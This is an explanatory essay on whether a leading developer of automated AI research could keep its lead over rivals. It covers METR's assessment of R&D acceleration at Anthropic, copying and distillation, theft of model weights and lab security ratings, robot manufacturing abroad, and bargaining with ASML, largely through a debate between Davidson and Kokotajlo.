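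METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic let METR publish the overall finding, which may still help rivals in the way Arrow described, because they now have better reason to think that automating research is worth the money.

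Rivals also can't copy models they have no access to. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress in public models alone could be explained by one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady improvement. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted too. A rival that distills public models may therefore be learning from a source that improves more slowly than the leader does.

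The 2026 figures imply a much smaller difference in usefulness between the latest AI and six-month-old AI than *AI 2027* did. Kokotajlo and his colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that by November AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. For one of their forecasts, they assumed a factor of 1.2 for May. A follower exactly six months behind would then get about 70 percent of the leader's speed-up, well above the 38 percent it needs in the example. In the original version of the catch-up model, these speed-ups would eventually raise the capability ratio from 1.2 to 1.4 and lengthen the clock-time lead from 4.4 to 4.8 months, gains far too small to leave the follower behind.

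The difference would grow if AI progress kept accelerating. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also now expects AI to automate AI research soon, but is much less sure that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

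METR's result rules out the most pessimistic view, that extra research labor achieves little unless computing power grows faster as well. But Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. A six-month lead would then equal 12 to 18 months of progress at the old speed, compared with 50 years if progress were 100 times faster.

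Automated research also makes computing power more important to a follower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which finding better algorithms depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments. In this model, a follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the computing power makes about 32 percent as much progress (the square root of a tenth). If AI does the labor, the follower can also run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so its progress falls to 10 percent of the leader's, even if its AI is just as good.

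Kokotajlo made a similar concession in 2025. He had suggested even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in AI, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But when he imagined Israel with 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States with more than ten times as much, he decided the United States would catch up quickly.

METR measured how fast Anthropic invents but did not measure copying, though other tests give a hint about it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI is still improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, but is weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

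AI may speed up copying before it speeds up the choice of new research directions, because a copier can check its work against the original, whereas an inventor has to decide what is worth making. That would favor Davidson's side of the argument. The copier's advantage is greatest for software, because a copier can compare two programs in seconds but has to build a chipmaking machine to find out whether the copy works.

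### Stealing the weights

AI systems that do research may not defect to a follower as human researchers can, but the follower can copy them by stealing their weights. This gives the follower the leader's model itself, which reverse engineering and distillation do not.

In the catch-up model, this would raise the follower's level to the leader's at once. If nothing else changed, the leader would regain half of its lead in about seven months, using the numbers from the trade example. But a stolen model that could do research would also raise *r*, the follower's own rate of innovation. If *r* became as high as *g*, the leader would not regain its lead. In practice the follower would probably still be short of processors, and in Cotra's simple model a tenth of the processors means a tenth of the progress, so the leader would start to pull ahead again.

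Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the risk of China stealing the first automated researcher undermines the case for racing ahead. American laboratories often say that they need a lead over China, partly so that they have time to work on safety, but such a theft would eliminate that lead.

The leading companies are not yet secure enough to prevent such a theft reliably. The usual measure is a five-level security scale from a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes that report as placing both companies at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over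 China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes it as placing them below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups, but even it can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

A defender has to guard against many kinds of attack. The RAND report identifies 38, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive helped write the report. If each kind independently had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 32 percent.

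Kokotajlo and his colleagues now think that if an American company trains an automated AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights. In 2025, Kokotajlo was fairly confident that hacking the leader would become much harder, but he was describing a leader already well ahead in automated research, whose AI could presumably help to defend it. The risk of theft may be highest just before a company reaches that point, when it has its first automated researcher but has not yet improved its security.

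A company loses few sales by protecting its model's weights, but its staff may find it harder to run experiments if fewer people and machines can access the model. A company also has too little reason to pay for this protection, since a theft would damage its country's lead as well as its own business. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

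### Building the machines abroad

Even if a country guarded its model weights perfectly, some of what its AI designed would still go abroad. Davidson predicts in an essay for Forethought that most manufacturing would happen outside the United States even if American companies had a large lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere.

This could last a long time, since robots that build more robots will mostly build them where they already are. Suppose three-quarters of these robots start out abroad. If robots everywhere double in number every year, three-quarters will still be abroad ten years later. If those at home double every ten months while those abroad still double every year, the robots at home will take about eight years to catch up.

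Davidson pointed out that the host countries could tax what the machines produced as well as learn from them. Kokotajlo replied that European colonizers had also built factories, mines and railroads on other people's land, often through peaceful trade, and had still dominated those places. He also doubted that tax revenue would buy the host countries much, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself and refuse to sell anything that might help a customer compete with it.

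Davidson found the comparison with colonialism chilling but reasonable. It probably fits some countries better than others. Germany today has the industry to use new techniques, as the United States did when the German chemists arrived. German engineers could learn a lot from advanced robots in their own factories, unless the robots became obsolete first.

A leader could avoid depending on foreign factories if its own machines multiplied fast enough. Forethought gives a rough calculation for one company that starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company has nine months before a rival matches its AI, its stock has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson expected such stock to double in about a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate,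 the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

During the discussion, Davidson came to think that the nine months should start later, when AI was no longer improving so rapidly by rewriting its own software. By then the company would have better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. He thought this made its success more plausible, but still unlikely.

Kokotajlo expected industry to grow faster. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like microscopic self-copying machines in less than three months between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. If AI did build such machines that quickly, the location of today's factories would hardly matter.

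Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what would follow if copying didn't keep pace. Davidson thought that AI software would eventually stop improving so fast, and that followers would then have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories still needed years to multiply, the followers would have time to copy the new machines. Kokotajlo expected factories to multiply while the software was still improving fast, so that by the time the followers had good enough AI, the leader would already account for more than half of the world's useful production.

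### Whether ASML could hold out for a share

The leader would also need some things that only one foreign company makes. Davidson's example was ASML's chipmaking machines. Suppose one AI company develops superintelligence first and wants to combine it with ASML's knowledge to build even better machines. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could refuse, wait six months and then deal with the second-place AI company.

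Kokotajlo thought the AI company could get around a refusal by ASML. It might buy ASML, hire away its employees, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work for the AI company. He expected it could build its own machines within six months. He saw ASML as close to the hardest case, and thought suppliers of robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing would find it much harder to unite against the leader.

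Davidson did not think theft would work, because companies like ASML keep important information on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. Hiring ASML's suppliers would be slow, since its factories contain many years' worth of those suppliers' output. He thought replacing ASML would take the leader many months even with far better AI. He also thought many other companies in the chip industry had monopolies comparable to TSMC's, though not as strong as ASML's.

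Bypassing ASML therefore makes sense only if the leader can build its own machines before the second-place company catches up. If that takes 12 months and the nearest rival is six months behind, ASML can wait for the rival's offer, and the leader would do better to share the profits with ASML. If the rival is 18 months behind, the leader can replace ASML before anyone else makes an offer. Kokotajlo thought the leader might also use political maneuvers or sabotage to keep its rivals from catching up. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because a supplier with no other buyer has little bargaining power.

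ASML's position also depends on which country the second-place company is in. If the rival six months behind an American leader were Chinese, ASML could sell to it only if the Dutch government lifted its export ban, though ASML could still sell to another American company.
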